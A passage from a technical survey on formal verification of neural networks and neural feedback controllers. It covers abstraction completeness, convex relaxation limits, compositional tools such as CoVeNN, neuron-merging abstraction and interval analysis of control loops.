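On the left, the verifier approximates the input before running f, while on the right it runs f on the exact input. Both sides approximate the output, so if they are equal, approximating the input as well loses no additional precision.

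Ranzato and Tapparo illustrate this with signs in *Generalizing the Paige-Tarjan Algorithm by Abstract Interpretation*. An analysis that tracks only signs describes −1 as "at most 0" and 1 as "at least 0", and adding those descriptions gives "any integer". The exact sum is 0, which has the more precise description "0". The sign domain is therefore incomplete for addition. It is complete for squaring, because the sign of a number determines the sign of its square.

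The reverse is true of intervals, which are complete for addition but not for squaring. The smallest sum comes from the two smallest terms and the largest from the two largest, so [−1, −1] + [1, 1] = [0, 0]. The squares of −1 and 1 are both 1, but the interval [−1, 1] also contains 0, so the analysis returns [0, 1]. Whether an abstraction is complete therefore depends on the function.

Ranzato and Tapparo also recall an earlier result that if any abstract version of f is complete, it is the best correct approximation. If the domain is incomplete for f, rewriting the analysis on that domain therefore cannot make it complete, and the verifier has to change the domain or move the cut.

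The equation only has to hold for the sets that reach the boundary, a weaker condition called local completeness. If the second component satisfies this condition for the set the first one produces, the two best approximations compose into the best approximation of the whole. The rotation example does not satisfy the condition for the diamond. Rotating the exact diamond gives [−1, 1]², while rotating the box around it and drawing a new box gives [−2, 2]².

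Carpenter and Giacobazzi proved in July 2026 that no general method can determine in advance which cuts are harmless. Their theorem covers any abstraction that loses some information but not all, and any non-empty set of inputs that the abstraction cannot describe exactly. In these cases, no algorithm can list exactly the locally complete programs or exactly the locally incomplete ones.

However, for the kinds of domain that static analysers normally use, they give a transformation that makes any program locally complete by deleting the outputs that cause the loss. For example, suppose a program returns 100 if its input is 7 and otherwise runs forever, and its only possible inputs are 0 and 10. The analysis represents these inputs as the interval [0, 10], which contains 7, so it predicts an output of 100, which can't happen. The transformed program never returns anything, and the analysis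 of it is exact. The transformation doesn't change the function that an already locally complete program computes, so the transformed programs cover every function that a locally complete program can compute.

The impossibility result concerns programs in general, including those with loops that may never end. For a feed-forward ReLU network with boxes at the boundary, a complete verifier could compute both sides of the equation and compare them, but that would require the exact analysis that the cut was supposed to avoid.

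### Shapes at the boundary

Verifiers of neural controllers use five main shapes. In the table, n is the number of signals that cross the boundary.

| Shape | What it is | Handles exactly | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | one interval for each signal | ReLU | 2n numbers |
| Zonotope | a centre plus m vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1 | linear layers | n(m + 1) numbers |
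| Convex polytope | all points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities | linear layers, extra linear constraints | can grow exponentially with n |
| Union of star sets | several zonotope-like sets whose factors must also satisfy linear inequalities | linear layers, ReLU | up to 2ᵏ sets for k uncertain neurons |
| Taylor model | a polynomial in earlier variables plus an interval for the remaining error | polynomials up to its degree | number of coefficients grows quickly |

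A box preserves the range of each signal and loses every relation between signals. The ranges are enough for a ReLU layer, which treats each signal separately and maps a box to a box. The lost relations matter for a linear layer because it mixes the signals.

A zonotope keeps linear relations between signals, because several signals can depend on the same factor. Applying a linear layer to it requires transforming only its centre and vectors. A ReLU bends the set, and tools usually enclose the result by adding a new vector for each uncertain neuron. A zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so cutting off one corner generally leaves a set that is not a zonotope.

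Convex polytopes don't have to be symmetric, but they can take a lot of computation. In n dimensions, a box has 2n faces and 2ⁿ corners, while the set where |x₁| + … + |xₙ| ≤ 1 has 2n corners and 2ⁿ faces. A tool that needs lists of both faces and corners therefore has to handle an exponentially long list for either shape. Some sets, such as a disc, have no smallest convex polytope around them. This problem does not arise for a ReLU network with a bounded polytope of inputs, since the exact output set is a finite union of bounded polytopes and has a smallest convex polytope around it.

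A union of star sets can capture a ReLU network's output exactly because, like branch and bound, it splits whenever a neuron could be either active or inactive. Taylor models are better suited to the plant, whose motion is usually smooth. They describe the present state as a function of earlier variables, which gives the next component a relational contract. However, they grow quickly with the number of variables. A polynomial of degree 4 has 126 coefficients in five variables and 1,001 in ten.

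The choice of shape matters for the earlier network with two identical neurons, whose output is always 0. If the verifier cuts the network after the neurons, the exact set at the cut is the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The smallest box containing it is the whole unit square. A zonotope or polytope can represent the segment exactly, which is enough to prove that the output is 0. But a tool that encloses each neuron separately, whether by the triangle relaxation or with a new zonotope vector for each, still gets a bound of 0.5. That loss comes from how the tool computes the shape, since the shape itself is adequate.

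### A true property that no convex shape can prove

Treating several neurons together removes that loss. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, asked whether it would always be enough, and proved that it is not. Their example is a small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

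z₁ = −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5,
z₂ = −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5,

and ReLU neurons turn these into u₁ = max(0, z₁) and u₂ = max(0, z₂). The rest of the network uses four more ReLU neurons to compute

y = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|.

The sum z₁ + z₂ equals −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. So if both neurons are on, u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1. If one is off, its value is 0 and the other can reach 2. The possible values of (u₁, u₂) therefore form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus a line segment along each axis from 1 to 2.

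In the triangle, y = 2 − u₁ − u₂, which is at least 1. On each spike, one of the two signals is 0 and contributes |0 − 1| = 1, so y is again at least 1, and the true minimum is 1.

Now suppose the verifier cuts the network after the first ReLU layer and encloses the possible values there in a convex set. The input (−1, −1) gives the point (2, 0), and the input (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). A convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1). No input produces this point, and y is 0 there. The lower bound on y is therefore at most 0, and the verifier cannot prove the true claim that y ≥ 0.5. This holds for every box, zonotope and convex polytope, however tight. Analysing the later layers more carefully does not help, because constraints on those layers never remove a point from the set at the cut.

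A contract strong enough for the proof would state that u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1, or u₁ = 0, or u₂ = 0. A single convex shape cannot express this kind of "or", which the contract for the absolute-value procedure also needed (r = x or r = −x).

The loss can be arbitrarily large. If the last layer's weights are 100 times larger, the true minimum becomes 100, but the bound is still 0. The output's true range grows by the same factor, from [1, 2] to [100, 200], so the relative error doesn't change in this example. But Mao and colleagues show that the relative error can be arbitrarily large too.

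No fixed block size avoids this loss for all networks, and neither does joining a fixed share of the layers. Analysing several layers as one block, as large-block encoding does for programs, would work for this network, because a block that covers every layer gives exact bounds. But a network can be padded with any number of layers that do nothing, since all values are non-negative after a ReLU and another ReLU leaves them unchanged. Suppose a tool always joins 90% of the layers. If the original network has 5 layers and the padding has 95, a block of 90 layers cannot span the padding. Somewhere between the original layers on either side, the tool has to pass on a convex set, which again includes (1, 1).

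Mao and colleagues call this limit the universal convex barrier, and they checked their proofs in the proof assistant Lean. The barrier also applies to networks with sigmoid or tanh activations. Since the networks in the proofs are built to fail, the theorems do not show how much precision a typical trained controller loses.

### Case splits and added neurons

A case split gets past the barrier. In the example, cutting the input square once, at x₂ = 0, is enough to prove that y ≥ 0.5. If x₂ ≤ 0, then u₁ ≥ u₂, and the smallest convex shape around the remaining values is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). This triangle excludes the problem point (1, 1), and the smallest value of y in it is 2/3, at (1, 1/3). The other half is a mirror image, so y ≥ 2/3 everywhere.

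The verifier can get the exact minimum by splitting on the signs of z₁ and z₂. The four cases give a triangle, two line segments and a point, all convex, and the smallest bound among them is 1. Mao and colleagues prove the general rule that a convex analysis is exact if every piece of the input stays convex through every layer. They also show that the best layer-by-layer analysis never needs more pieces than one that treats neurons separately, and in one family of networks needs exponentially fewer. But that analysis takes a lot of computation, so using fewer pieces does not necessarily save time.

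Adding neurons can also make the analysis exact. In the example, one can append a step that computes

y′ = 1 + max(0, y − 1).

The true y is never below 1, so y′ always equals y and the new network computes the same function as the old one. Even a crude analysis now gives y′ ≥ 1. But adding the step requires already knowing that the minimum is 1, which is what the verification was meant to establish. Mao and colleagues accept that the construction is impractical.

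The way a network encodes a function affects how easy the function is to verify. For example, a network can compute the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1 as x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). The true maximum is 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. An analysis that also accounts for how x₂ limits the hidden neuron gives exactly 1. No network that computes this function has exact bounds when the analysis treats each neuron separately. Mao and colleagues suggest training networks specifically for analyses that treat neurons together, but leave this to future work.

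### An error budget

If some loss is unavoidable, we can try to limit it. For a system that is a chain of components, let Eᵢ be the largest distance from any point in the verifier's set after component i to the nearest point that can really occur there. The growth of Eᵢ depends on two quantities. The gain Lᵢ is the largest factor by which component i can stretch the distance between two inputs. The added error eᵢ is the furthest that the verifier's new set extends beyond the component's exact output on the set it received.

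Take any point p in the set after component i. Some point q in the previous set has an output within eᵢ of p. Some real state r lies within Eᵢ₋₁ of q, so the outputs for q and r are at most LᵢEᵢ₋₁ apart. The output for r really occurs, and its distance from p is at most the sum of the two. Therefore

Eᵢ = LᵢEᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ

is a safe bound on the error.

If three components each have a gain of 2 and an added error of 0.1, and the initial error is zero, the error bound is 0.1 after the first component, 0.3 after the second and 0.7 after the third. The proof succeeds if every real output is at least 1 away from the nearest forbidden output, but it is inconclusive if that margin is only 0.5.

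Writing out the sum shows where the error comes from:

E₃ = e₃ + L₃e₂ + L₃L₂e₁ = 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4.

The first component's error counts four times as much as the last one's because the two later components amplify it. Halving the first component's error would reduce the total to 0.5, while halving the last component's would reduce it only to 0.65. A verifier with limited time should spend more of it on the early boundaries, at least when the gains are above 1. When the gains are below 1, later components shrink earlier errors. With a gain of 0.5 and an added error of 0.1 per component, the total stays below 0.2 for a chain of any length. In a feedback loop, the same recursion applies at every control step.

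The budget gives the exact loss in the example from Mao and colleagues. The point (1, 1) is 0.707 away from the nearest possible value, (0.5, 0.5), and no point in the smallest convex shape is further from its nearest possible value. The rest of the network has a gain of √2, or about 1.414. Multiplying the distance by the gain gives 1, which is the gap between the true minimum of 1 and the bound of 0. Multiplying the last weights by 100 multiplies both the gain and the loss by 100.

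However, the budget is often larger than the true error. In the rotation example, the gain is 1 and the two boxes add errors of 1 and 1.41, so the budget is 2.41. The true error is 1.41, the distance from the corner (2, 2) to the original square. Multiplying gains can also overstate how sensitive a system is. In the network with two identical neurons, each half has a gain of √2, so their product is 2, but the output never changes.

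### Abstract Lipschitz continuity

The gain in the error budget is a Lipschitz constant, which measures how much a function can amplify differences. It applies to individual values, but the information passed across a boundary describes a set. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues, October 2026) extends the idea to such descriptions.

They build on partial completeness, which Campion had developed in earlier work. Completeness requires the approximate result to be identical to the description of the exact result, and partial completeness relaxes this by allowing a distance of at most ε between them. The distance might count the impossible values that the analysis adds, for instance 10 if the exact result is [0, 0] and the analysis returns [0, 10].

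Let η describe inputs, let ρ describe outputs, and let δ measure the distance between two descriptions. A function f is abstractly Lipschitz continuous with constant k if, for all inputs x and y,

δ(ρ(f(x)), ρ(f(y))) ≤ k · δ(η(x), η(y)).

One of their examples is a simple malware detector that counts how often a suspicious byte appears in a file and reports the count only as a range, such as 0–9 or 10–19. Because the input description ignores the order of the bytes, reordering a file must leave the report unchanged. Editing one byte can move the report by at most one range. The constant is 10, the width of a range.

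If the analysis uses the same kind of description for inputs and outputs, and two different descriptions are never at distance 0, the condition holds only when the abstraction is complete, whatever the value of k. A set and its own approximation have the same description, so the distance between them is 0. The distance between their outputs can be at most k times that, which is also 0, so the outputs have the same description too.

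The rotation example shows that a function can have a finite Lipschitz constant and still fail this condition. A 45-degree turn preserves all distances between points, so its ordinary Lipschitz constant is 1. But when the descriptions are boxes, the diamond and the box around it have the same description before the turn and different ones after it, so no finite k satisfies the condition.

A second theorem, closer to the error budget, covers an analysis that approximates its inputs with a different description from the one used to establish k. If that approximation moves each input by at most ε, measured through the original description, the analysis is off by at most kε. This bound corresponds to the term LᵢEᵢ₋₁ but does not include the added error eᵢ, because the theorem compares results only after approximating both outputs. The bound can be loose. In one of the paper's examples, an analysis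 that tracks only whether numbers are odd or even has a bound of 2, but its error is never more than 1.

Ordinary Lipschitz constants multiply under composition, but here composition needs a further condition, because the description at the end of the first component may differ from the one the second component starts with. Campion and colleagues require a number t such that distances under the second description are at most t times the distances under the first. If the constants of the components are k and k′, the constant of the whole is then k·t·k′. When the two descriptions are the same, t is 1. Sometimes no finite t exists. For example, if the first description records only signs and the second records whether a number is even, the distance between 2 and 3 is zero under the first and positive under the second. The rule then gives an infinite constant, which is correct but useless.

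When a program can take either of two branches, the proof needs a limit on how much merging the two sets of results can increase the distance. A loop has the constant 1/(1 − k) for any number of passes, where k is the constant for one pass. This holds if k is less than 1, the description is the same before and after each pass, and distances add when results merge. If each pass halves distances, for example, the loop's constant is 2. If k is 1 or more, the general rule gives infinity, but a separate rule can give a finite constant when the loop is sure to settle within a known number of passes. The paper's worked examples are short programs. Applying the rules to a neural controller would first require constants for its layers and for the plant.

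## Dividing or shrinking the network

When a neural network is too large for a verifier's memory, the verifier can cut it into consecutive pieces and check them one at a time, or replace it with a smaller network that over-approximates it. Both methods lose precision and use refinement to recover some of it.

### Checking one piece at a time

*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, by Hai Duong and three colleagues (NeurIPS 2025), presents CoVeNN, a tool that cuts the network into pieces and uses an existing verifier to check them. The experiments used α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which both combine bound propagation with branch and bound.

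Suppose a network N consists of N₁ followed by N₂, and the specification is {P} N {Q}. CoVeNN looks for a contract I such that {P} N₁ {I} and {I} N₂ {Q} both hold. Together they prove the specification. The argument cannot be circular, because signals only flow forwards. The contract is always a box, with one interval for each signal that crosses the cut.

CoVeNN cuts between layers, since existing verifiers can handle the resulting pieces. It prefers to cut where the network is narrow, so that fewer signals cross, and late in the network, which Duong and colleagues expect to reduce imprecision. The error budget suggests that this is because fewer layers remain after a late cut to amplify the error. CoVeNN also makes each piece as large as the underlying verifier can handle, which keeps the number of cuts low. In the experiments it never used more than three pieces.

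The tool then goes through these steps:

1. The verifier computes bounds on the outputs of each piece in turn, and the bounds for one piece become the input range of the next. This gives a coarse box at every cut. If the last piece satisfies Q, the proof is complete.
2. A gradient search over the permitted inputs looks for the lowest and highest values that each signal really takes. This gives an inner box. Some real outputs may lie outside it, because the search can miss the extremes.
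3. CoVeNN chooses a box between the two. If a signal's upper limit is s in the inner box and o in the coarse box, the new limit is s + F(o − s). The fraction F was 1/3 or 1/2 in the experiments.
4. The verifier tries to prove that the outputs stay within the new limits. To save time, it does this only for the signals with the widest intervals.
5. If the verifier cannot prove a limit, CoVeNN loosens it to the value that the verifier did prove.
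6. The next piece starts from the improved box. If the last piece still fails, another round begins, up to a maximum of four rounds or one hour.

A bad guess in step 3 can waste time but cannot make the result unsound, because CoVeNN only passes on limits that the verifier has proved.

### An example with two inputs

The paper illustrates the method with a small network whose inputs are x₁ in [−2, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 1]. The specification is y₁ > y₂. Two signals, here called a and b, cross the cut.

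| Box | a | b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | [−5, 5] | [−10, 10] | valid for N₁, but N₂ fails on it |
| Inner | [−2, 2] | [−4, 4] | N₁ has outputs outside it |
| Guess | [−3, 3] | [−5, 5] | the verifier cannot prove it for N₁ |
| Loosened | [−4, 4] | [−7, 7] | valid for N₁, and N₂ satisfies y₁ > y₂ |

When the verifier tries to prove a ≤ 3, it can show only that a exceeds 3 by at most 1, so the limit becomes 4. For b ≤ 5 the excess is at most 2, so the limit becomes 7. The lower limits move in the same way. The final box has an area of 112, compared with 200 for the coarse one, and the reduction is enough for the proof. (The numbers are only illustrative, since no single value of F gives the guess in the table.)

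A usable box must be large enough to contain every output of N₁ and small enough that N₂ satisfies the specification everywhere in it. Sometimes no such box exists. In the earlier network with two identical neurons, even the smallest box at the cut includes the point (1, 0), where the output would be 1, so refining the box cannot prove y ≤ 0.25.

A contract could instead record which neurons are on and which are off. Prophecy, a tool that Gopinath and colleagues published in 2019, infers such contracts from training data. Duong and colleagues object that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of neurons, that the user has to choose the layer, and that its published results cover only small networks such as ACAS Xu.

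### What CoVeNN proved

The evaluation used seven image networks with 20 properties each, on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Four of the networks are ResNets, classifiers of increasing depth, and their properties require that small changes to an image leave its class the same. The other three are autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. Their properties require that the reconstruction of a slightly altered image stay close to the original.

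The table shows how many of the 20 properties each method proved with NeuralSAT as the verifier.

| Network | Layers | Neurons | Undivided | CoVeNN without refinement | CoVeNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, base | 20 | 43,000 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 86,000 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 44,000 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| ResNet6 | 20 | 283,000 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| ResNet12 | 38 | 627,000 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
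| ResNet18 | 56 | 700,000 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| ResNet36 | 110 | 1,032,000 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | | | 14 | 45 | 95 |

These figures come from the version of the paper that Duong and colleagues submitted to the conference, and their conference slides repeat the three totals. With α,β-CROWN the totals were lower, at 11 for the undivided network and 59 for CoVeNN, partly because several of α,β-CROWN's optimisations did not support one type of layer in the autoencoders. Duong and colleagues also did not tune it as thoroughly as its developers do for competitions.

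Most of the gain comes from using less memory. On five of the seven networks, both verifiers that do not divide the network ran out of memory or time on every property. Running them on the CPU, with 128 GB of memory, did not help because either the operating system stopped them or a single pass of bound computation took more than 30 minutes. However, a network's size alone does not determine how much memory a proof needs, as α,β-CROWN's results on the much larger VGG-16 show.

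The experiment does not show how much precision is lost when a network is divided. CoVeNN left ResNet6 in one piece, since the other verifiers could handle it whole, and proved the same 11 properties as NeuralSAT. Measuring the loss would require networks that a verifier can check both whole and in pieces. No tool in the study could settle 42 of the 140 properties. Some of these may be true but unproved because the boxes were too loose, and others may be false.

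Refinement accounts for 50 of the 95 proofs, 41 on the autoencoders and nine on ResNet18. It made no difference on ResNet12 and ResNet36. Tightening more signals in each round helps only up to a point, because each new limit takes time to check. CoVeNN proved 83 properties with 64 signals per round, 95 with 128, and at most 92 with 256.

The deep autoencoder was the clearest failure. CoVeNN proved only a quarter of its properties, but proved all of them for the base autoencoder, which has about as many neurons. On 15 of the 20 problems, refinement was still running when the hour ended. Depth can't be the only reason, since ResNet36 has almost four times as many layers. The type of property probably matters too. All 3,072 values in a reconstructed image must stay within their limits, whereas a classifier only has to give the right class the highest score. Loose boxes are more likely to cause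 a failure when there are so many limits.

CoVeNN can prove a specification but cannot refute one, because a violation in N₂ may come from a point in the box that N₁ never produces. It therefore answers only "unsat" or "unknown". Finding counterexamples requires a separate search that runs the whole network on many inputs, which needs much less memory than computing bounds. Duong and colleagues plan to use counterexamples to decide which intervals to tighten, much as CEGAR does for programs.

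### Merging neurons

The other approach keeps the network in one piece but reduces the number of neurons. Suppose a network N has one output and must satisfy N(x) ≤ c for every permitted input x. If a smaller network N̄ always satisfies N̄(x) ≥ N(x), a proof that N̄ never exceeds c also covers N. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) showed how to build such a network by merging neurons two at a time.

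Many other specifications can be put into this form by adding a few neurons at the end. For example, suppose that y₂ must not exceed y₁ or y₃. The quantity

max(0, y₂ − y₁) + max(0, y₂ − y₃)

is positive exactly when y₂ exceeds at least one of them, so the specification becomes a requirement that this new output stays at 0.

Merging two arbitrary neurons could lower the output, which would make the proof unsound. The method therefore first rewrites the network so that every hidden neuron falls into one of four classes, according to whether its outgoing weights are all positive or all negative and whether raising its value always raises or always lowers the final output.

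If a neuron has both positive and negative outgoing weights, the method replaces it with two copies that have the same incoming weights. One copy keeps the positive outgoing weights and the other keeps the negative ones. The method then works backwards from the output. If a copy feeds some neurons that raise the output and some that lower it, the method divides it again. The rewritten network computes the same function as the original and has at most four times as many neurons.

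Two neurons can now merge if they are in the same layer and the same class. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) explains that the merged neuron's outgoing weights are the sums of the original ones, and that each incoming weight is the larger or the smaller of the two originals. For neurons that raise the output, the larger weight is the safe choice when the incoming values cannot be negative, as after a ReLU layer.

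For example, let u and v be the outputs of an earlier ReLU layer, each between 0 and 1, and let

h₁ = max(0, 2u − v),
h₂ = max(0, u + v),
y = h₁ + h₂.

Both neurons have positive outgoing weights, and both raise y. Merging them gives

h = max(0, 2u + v),
y′ = 2h.

Since u and v are never negative, h is at least as large as h₁ and h₂, so y′ is at least as large as y. The maximum of y is 3, while the maximum of y′ is 6.

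If the specification is y ≤ 7, the smaller network is enough to prove it. If the specification is y ≤ 4, the verifier finds a counterexample at u = v = 1, where y′ is 6. The tool runs the original network on the same values and gets y = 3, so the counterexample is spurious. It splits the merged neuron and tries again, and the proof succeeds.

In a real network, the tool can keep merging until each hidden layer has at most four neurons, one for each class. It then splits merged neurons only when a spurious counterexample shows that the network has become too coarse. The tool uses heuristics to choose which neurons to merge or split, and one option is a split that rules out the latest spurious counterexample. The process always ends, because undoing all the merges restores the original function. A counterexample that also violates the specification on the original network is real, so this method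 can refute specifications as well as prove them.

In the worst case, abstraction makes verification harder. If every merge has to be undone, the verifier has checked a series of smaller networks for nothing and is left with one that may have four times as many neurons as the original.

Elboher and colleagues added their method to the verifier Marabou and tested it on ACAS Xu. In most cases it performed significantly better than Marabou alone, and a small merged network was usually enough to decide whether the property held. ACAS Xu is now easy for the best verifiers, so it is no longer a good test of whether merging is worthwhile.

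### Newer forms of abstraction

*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) still used the same four classes and refinement loop. A more recent method, part of the MATLAB toolbox CORA, which computes reachable sets, does without the classes. It looks for neurons whose values stay within similar ranges over the permitted inputs, removes them, and adds an interval to the next layer to cover everything they could have contributed.

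Suppose two neurons have the ranges [0.9, 1.0] and [0.95, 1.05], and a neuron in the next layer gives them the weights 2 and −1. Their combined contribution is at least 2 × 0.9 − 1.05 = 0.75 and at most 2 × 1.0 − 0.95 = 1.05. CORA can delete both neurons and add the interval [0.75, 1.05] to the next-layer neuron's input.

This method works for activation functions other than ReLU, and the network doesn't need to grow before it shrinks. However, the smaller network is valid only for the input range that CORA used to calculate the intervals. The method in effect encloses the deleted neurons' values in a box, so it works best when their ranges are narrow.

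Abstraction also adds a possible source of error, because a bug in the merging code could produce a smaller network that does not over-approximate the original, even if the verifier is right about the smaller network. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose a checkable proof in two parts, the first showing that the smaller network meets the specification and the second that it over-approximates the original. Marabou can already produce the first part, so they contribute a method for the second, based on CORA's intervals.

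Elboher and colleagues expect the combined proof to be shorter than an ordinary one. Marabou's proofs grow with the number of case splits, so removing neurons could shorten them a great deal. They present this as work in progress and leave the evaluation for later. If the method works, it would help provide the checkable "unsat" answers that the organisers of VNN-COMP want.

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, keep every neuron but compute joint bounds for only a small group, using ordinary single-neuron bounds for the rest. Joint bounds can preserve relations that merging neurons would discard, but computing them for every neuron takes too long. They choose the group using existing branch-and-bound heuristics for finding the neurons whose loose bounds reduce precision most. On networks that recognise handwritten digits, adding this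 method to Marabou let it solve 49% more problems and cut its running time by 17%.

### Whether a network has natural parts

CoVeNN cuts a network where few signals cross, and the merging methods group neurons by the signs of their weights or by their ranges. None of these methods uses knowledge of what the neurons do. Such knowledge would help to choose cuts and contracts only if the network has parts with separate purposes.

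In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) hold that a network "admits no semantically meaningful decomposition". In one of their examples, a neural network steers a car in a crosswind. The model of the car has variables for position and velocity, which an engineer can reason about. The network's hidden layers process the same information, but in a form with no readable meaning. Daggitt and colleagues therefore treat the network as a single component and put the contract between it and the rest of the system.

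They state this as a premise and do not test it. Even if it is true, it does not rule out methods like CoVeNN, because a contract at a hidden layer has to be true and strong enough for the proof but does not have to be understandable to people.

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, tested whether trained classifiers have separable parts. They tried to extract one component for each class. Each component was a copy of the network with about half of its neurons or channels removed and the remaining weights unchanged. To classify an input, they ran all the components and chose the class with the highest score. A network passed if it met three conditions:

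- The components together chose a different class from the original network on at most 10% of difficult inputs. These were the 20% of samples on which the original network's top class had the smallest lead over the runner-up.
- No two components shared more than half of the neurons that at least one of them used.
- Each component left out at least 30% of the network.

They tested four combinations of network and task, and only one passed. In that one, the language model BERT-small sorted texts from DBPedia, a database derived from Wikipedia, into 14 categories. The components disagreed with the original on 5.2% of difficult inputs, or 6.4% with an allowance for sampling error. Results varied widely by class, and the worst component disagreed on about half of its difficult inputs. When the same model sorted news articles into four topics, the combined disagreement was 21%. Two image classifiers,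 ResNet-34 and the vision transformer DeiT-small, also failed because disagreement was too high.

The first two conditions are both necessary. Wanda, an ordinary method for removing weights, produced components that disagreed with the original on only 1% of difficult inputs. But the components overlapped by 99%, so Wanda had produced nearly the same smaller network for every class.

Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers are easier to divide than image networks, which they think spread information about each class over many shared neurons. They may be right, but the evidence is limited, because their method failed on one of the two language tasks and both image classifiers used the same set of small images. A different way of extracting components might succeed where theirs failed.

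Passing the test is also weaker evidence of natural parts than it seems. Two randomly chosen halves of a network would share about a third of the neurons in the two halves combined. The largest overlap in the successful case was close to that, at 0.36. The components therefore differ, but this does not establish that each one specialises in its class. The network may have many more neurons than it needs for the task.

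Components that usually agree with the original network can still disagree with it on a critical input, so a proof about the components does not carry over to the original. Merging avoids this problem because its construction guarantees N̄(x) ≥ N(x) for every permitted input. Lee and colleagues write in their introduction that decomposition makes verification scale better, but in their conclusion they leave the connection between decomposition and verification to future work.

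### When understanding shortens a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied more directly whether understanding a network makes it easier to prove something about it. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest number in a short list, then devised 102 computer-assisted strategies for proving a lower bound on a transformer's accuracy. Unlike the other specifications in this section, a lower bound on accuracy allows some wrong answers.

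The simplest proof is to run the transformer on every possible list and count the correct answers. This gives an exact result, but the number of lists grows exponentially with their length. There are almost 17 million lists of four numbers when each number can take 64 values. A shorter proof must cover many lists at once. To construct such proofs, Gross and colleagues used mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. They found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the algorithm, and that a more accurate account of it led to tighter bounds.

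These results count against a strict reading of Daggitt and colleagues' claim. At least for a small network with a simple task, people found a meaningful mechanism inside the network and used it in a proof. It is an open question whether they could do the same for a controller, whose specification would usually have to hold for every input.

The main obstacle was the part of the network that the explanation left out. Suppose an explanation replaces a large table of weights with a simple pattern. The differences between the two are small but have no visible structure, so a short proof has to assume the worst about them. The network combines several such tables, and the worst cases compound. If four factors could each be 5% too large, their product could be almost 22% too large, even if the real errors mostly cancel. Calculating the differences exactly would avoid this loss of precision but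 bring back much of the long computation that the simple pattern was meant to replace.

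## Separating the controller from the system it steers

Verifying the controller separately from the plant avoids having to find meaningful parts inside the network. But the two form a feedback loop, so any precision lost between them carries into the next step, and a controller may run for hundreds of steps.

### A loop with one state

Let the state x be a number between −1 and 1. At every step the plant adds the control signal u to it:

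next x = x + u,  u = −0.5x.

A one-line formula takes the place of the neural network here, which keeps the arithmetic exact.

A verifier that substitutes the controller into the plant gets next x = 0.5x. The interval [−1, 1] then halves at every step, and after ten steps its ends are within 0.001 of zero.

Now suppose the verifier checks the two parts separately, and the controller's contract gives only the range of its output. For x in [−1, 1], u lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. The plant check must allow any x with any u, so the next state can be anywhere in [−1.5, 1.5]. Then u lies in [−0.75, 0.75], and the state after that can be anywhere in [−2.25, 2.25]. The interval grows by a factor of 1.5 at every step, or about 58-fold in ten steps, so a stable system looks unstable.

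The growth comes from pairs of values that never occur together. The state 1.5 requires x = 1 and u = 0.5, but the controller outputs 0.5 only when x = −1. A better network verifier would not help, because the range of u is already exact.

The same thing can happen when the plant is stable without any controller. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) gives an example with two state variables, in which the plant returns to its rest point by itself and the controller speeds up the return. The aim is to find a box around the rest point that the system never leaves. An analysis that uses only the controller's output range cannot find such a box, whatever its size or proportions. On the upper edge of any box the controller pushes the state inwards, but its output range also includes the push it gives on the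 lower edge, which would drive the state out if it were applied on the upper edge.

Computing a separate range for each edge of the box recovers part of the loss. It proves that the system stays inside the box if the width is between 0.5 and 1.25 times the height. Substituting the controller into the plant raises the upper limit to 2.5.

### Splitting the states into cells

A verifier can keep the simple range contract and make it more precise by splitting the states into cells. In the one-state loop, take a cell of width h with its centre at c. Within the cell, x is at most h/2 from c, and u is at most h/4 from −0.5c. The next state is therefore at most 0.75h from 0.5c. The outermost cell has its centre at 1 − h/2, so the largest next state is

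0.5(1 − h/2) + 0.75h = 0.5 + 0.5h.

A single cell of width 2 gives the earlier bound of 1.5. Cells of width 0.1 tighten it to 0.55, close to the true value of 0.5.

Cell-based methods usually round the result out to whole cells, so that they need to compute each cell's successors only once. With cells of width 0.1, the bound of 0.55 becomes 0.6. The next bounds are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, where the bound stays even though the real state keeps approaching zero. This happens because the cell [0.1, 0.2] appears to lead back into itself. Its real successors lie in [0.05, 0.1], but the range contract gives [0, 0.15], which overlaps the cell.

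Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, dealt with this problem by dividing any cell that appeared among its own successors. Their test case was the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one. They proved that the car reaches the top from every starting point. The proof needed 341,523 cells, although the car has only two state variables, position and velocity. Many cells were at low speeds, where the position changes little in one step.

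Because their method analyses the network and the plant separately, it works with any network verifier. Finding the possible actions in every cell took 73 seconds with ReluVal and almost 16 hours with Reluplex.

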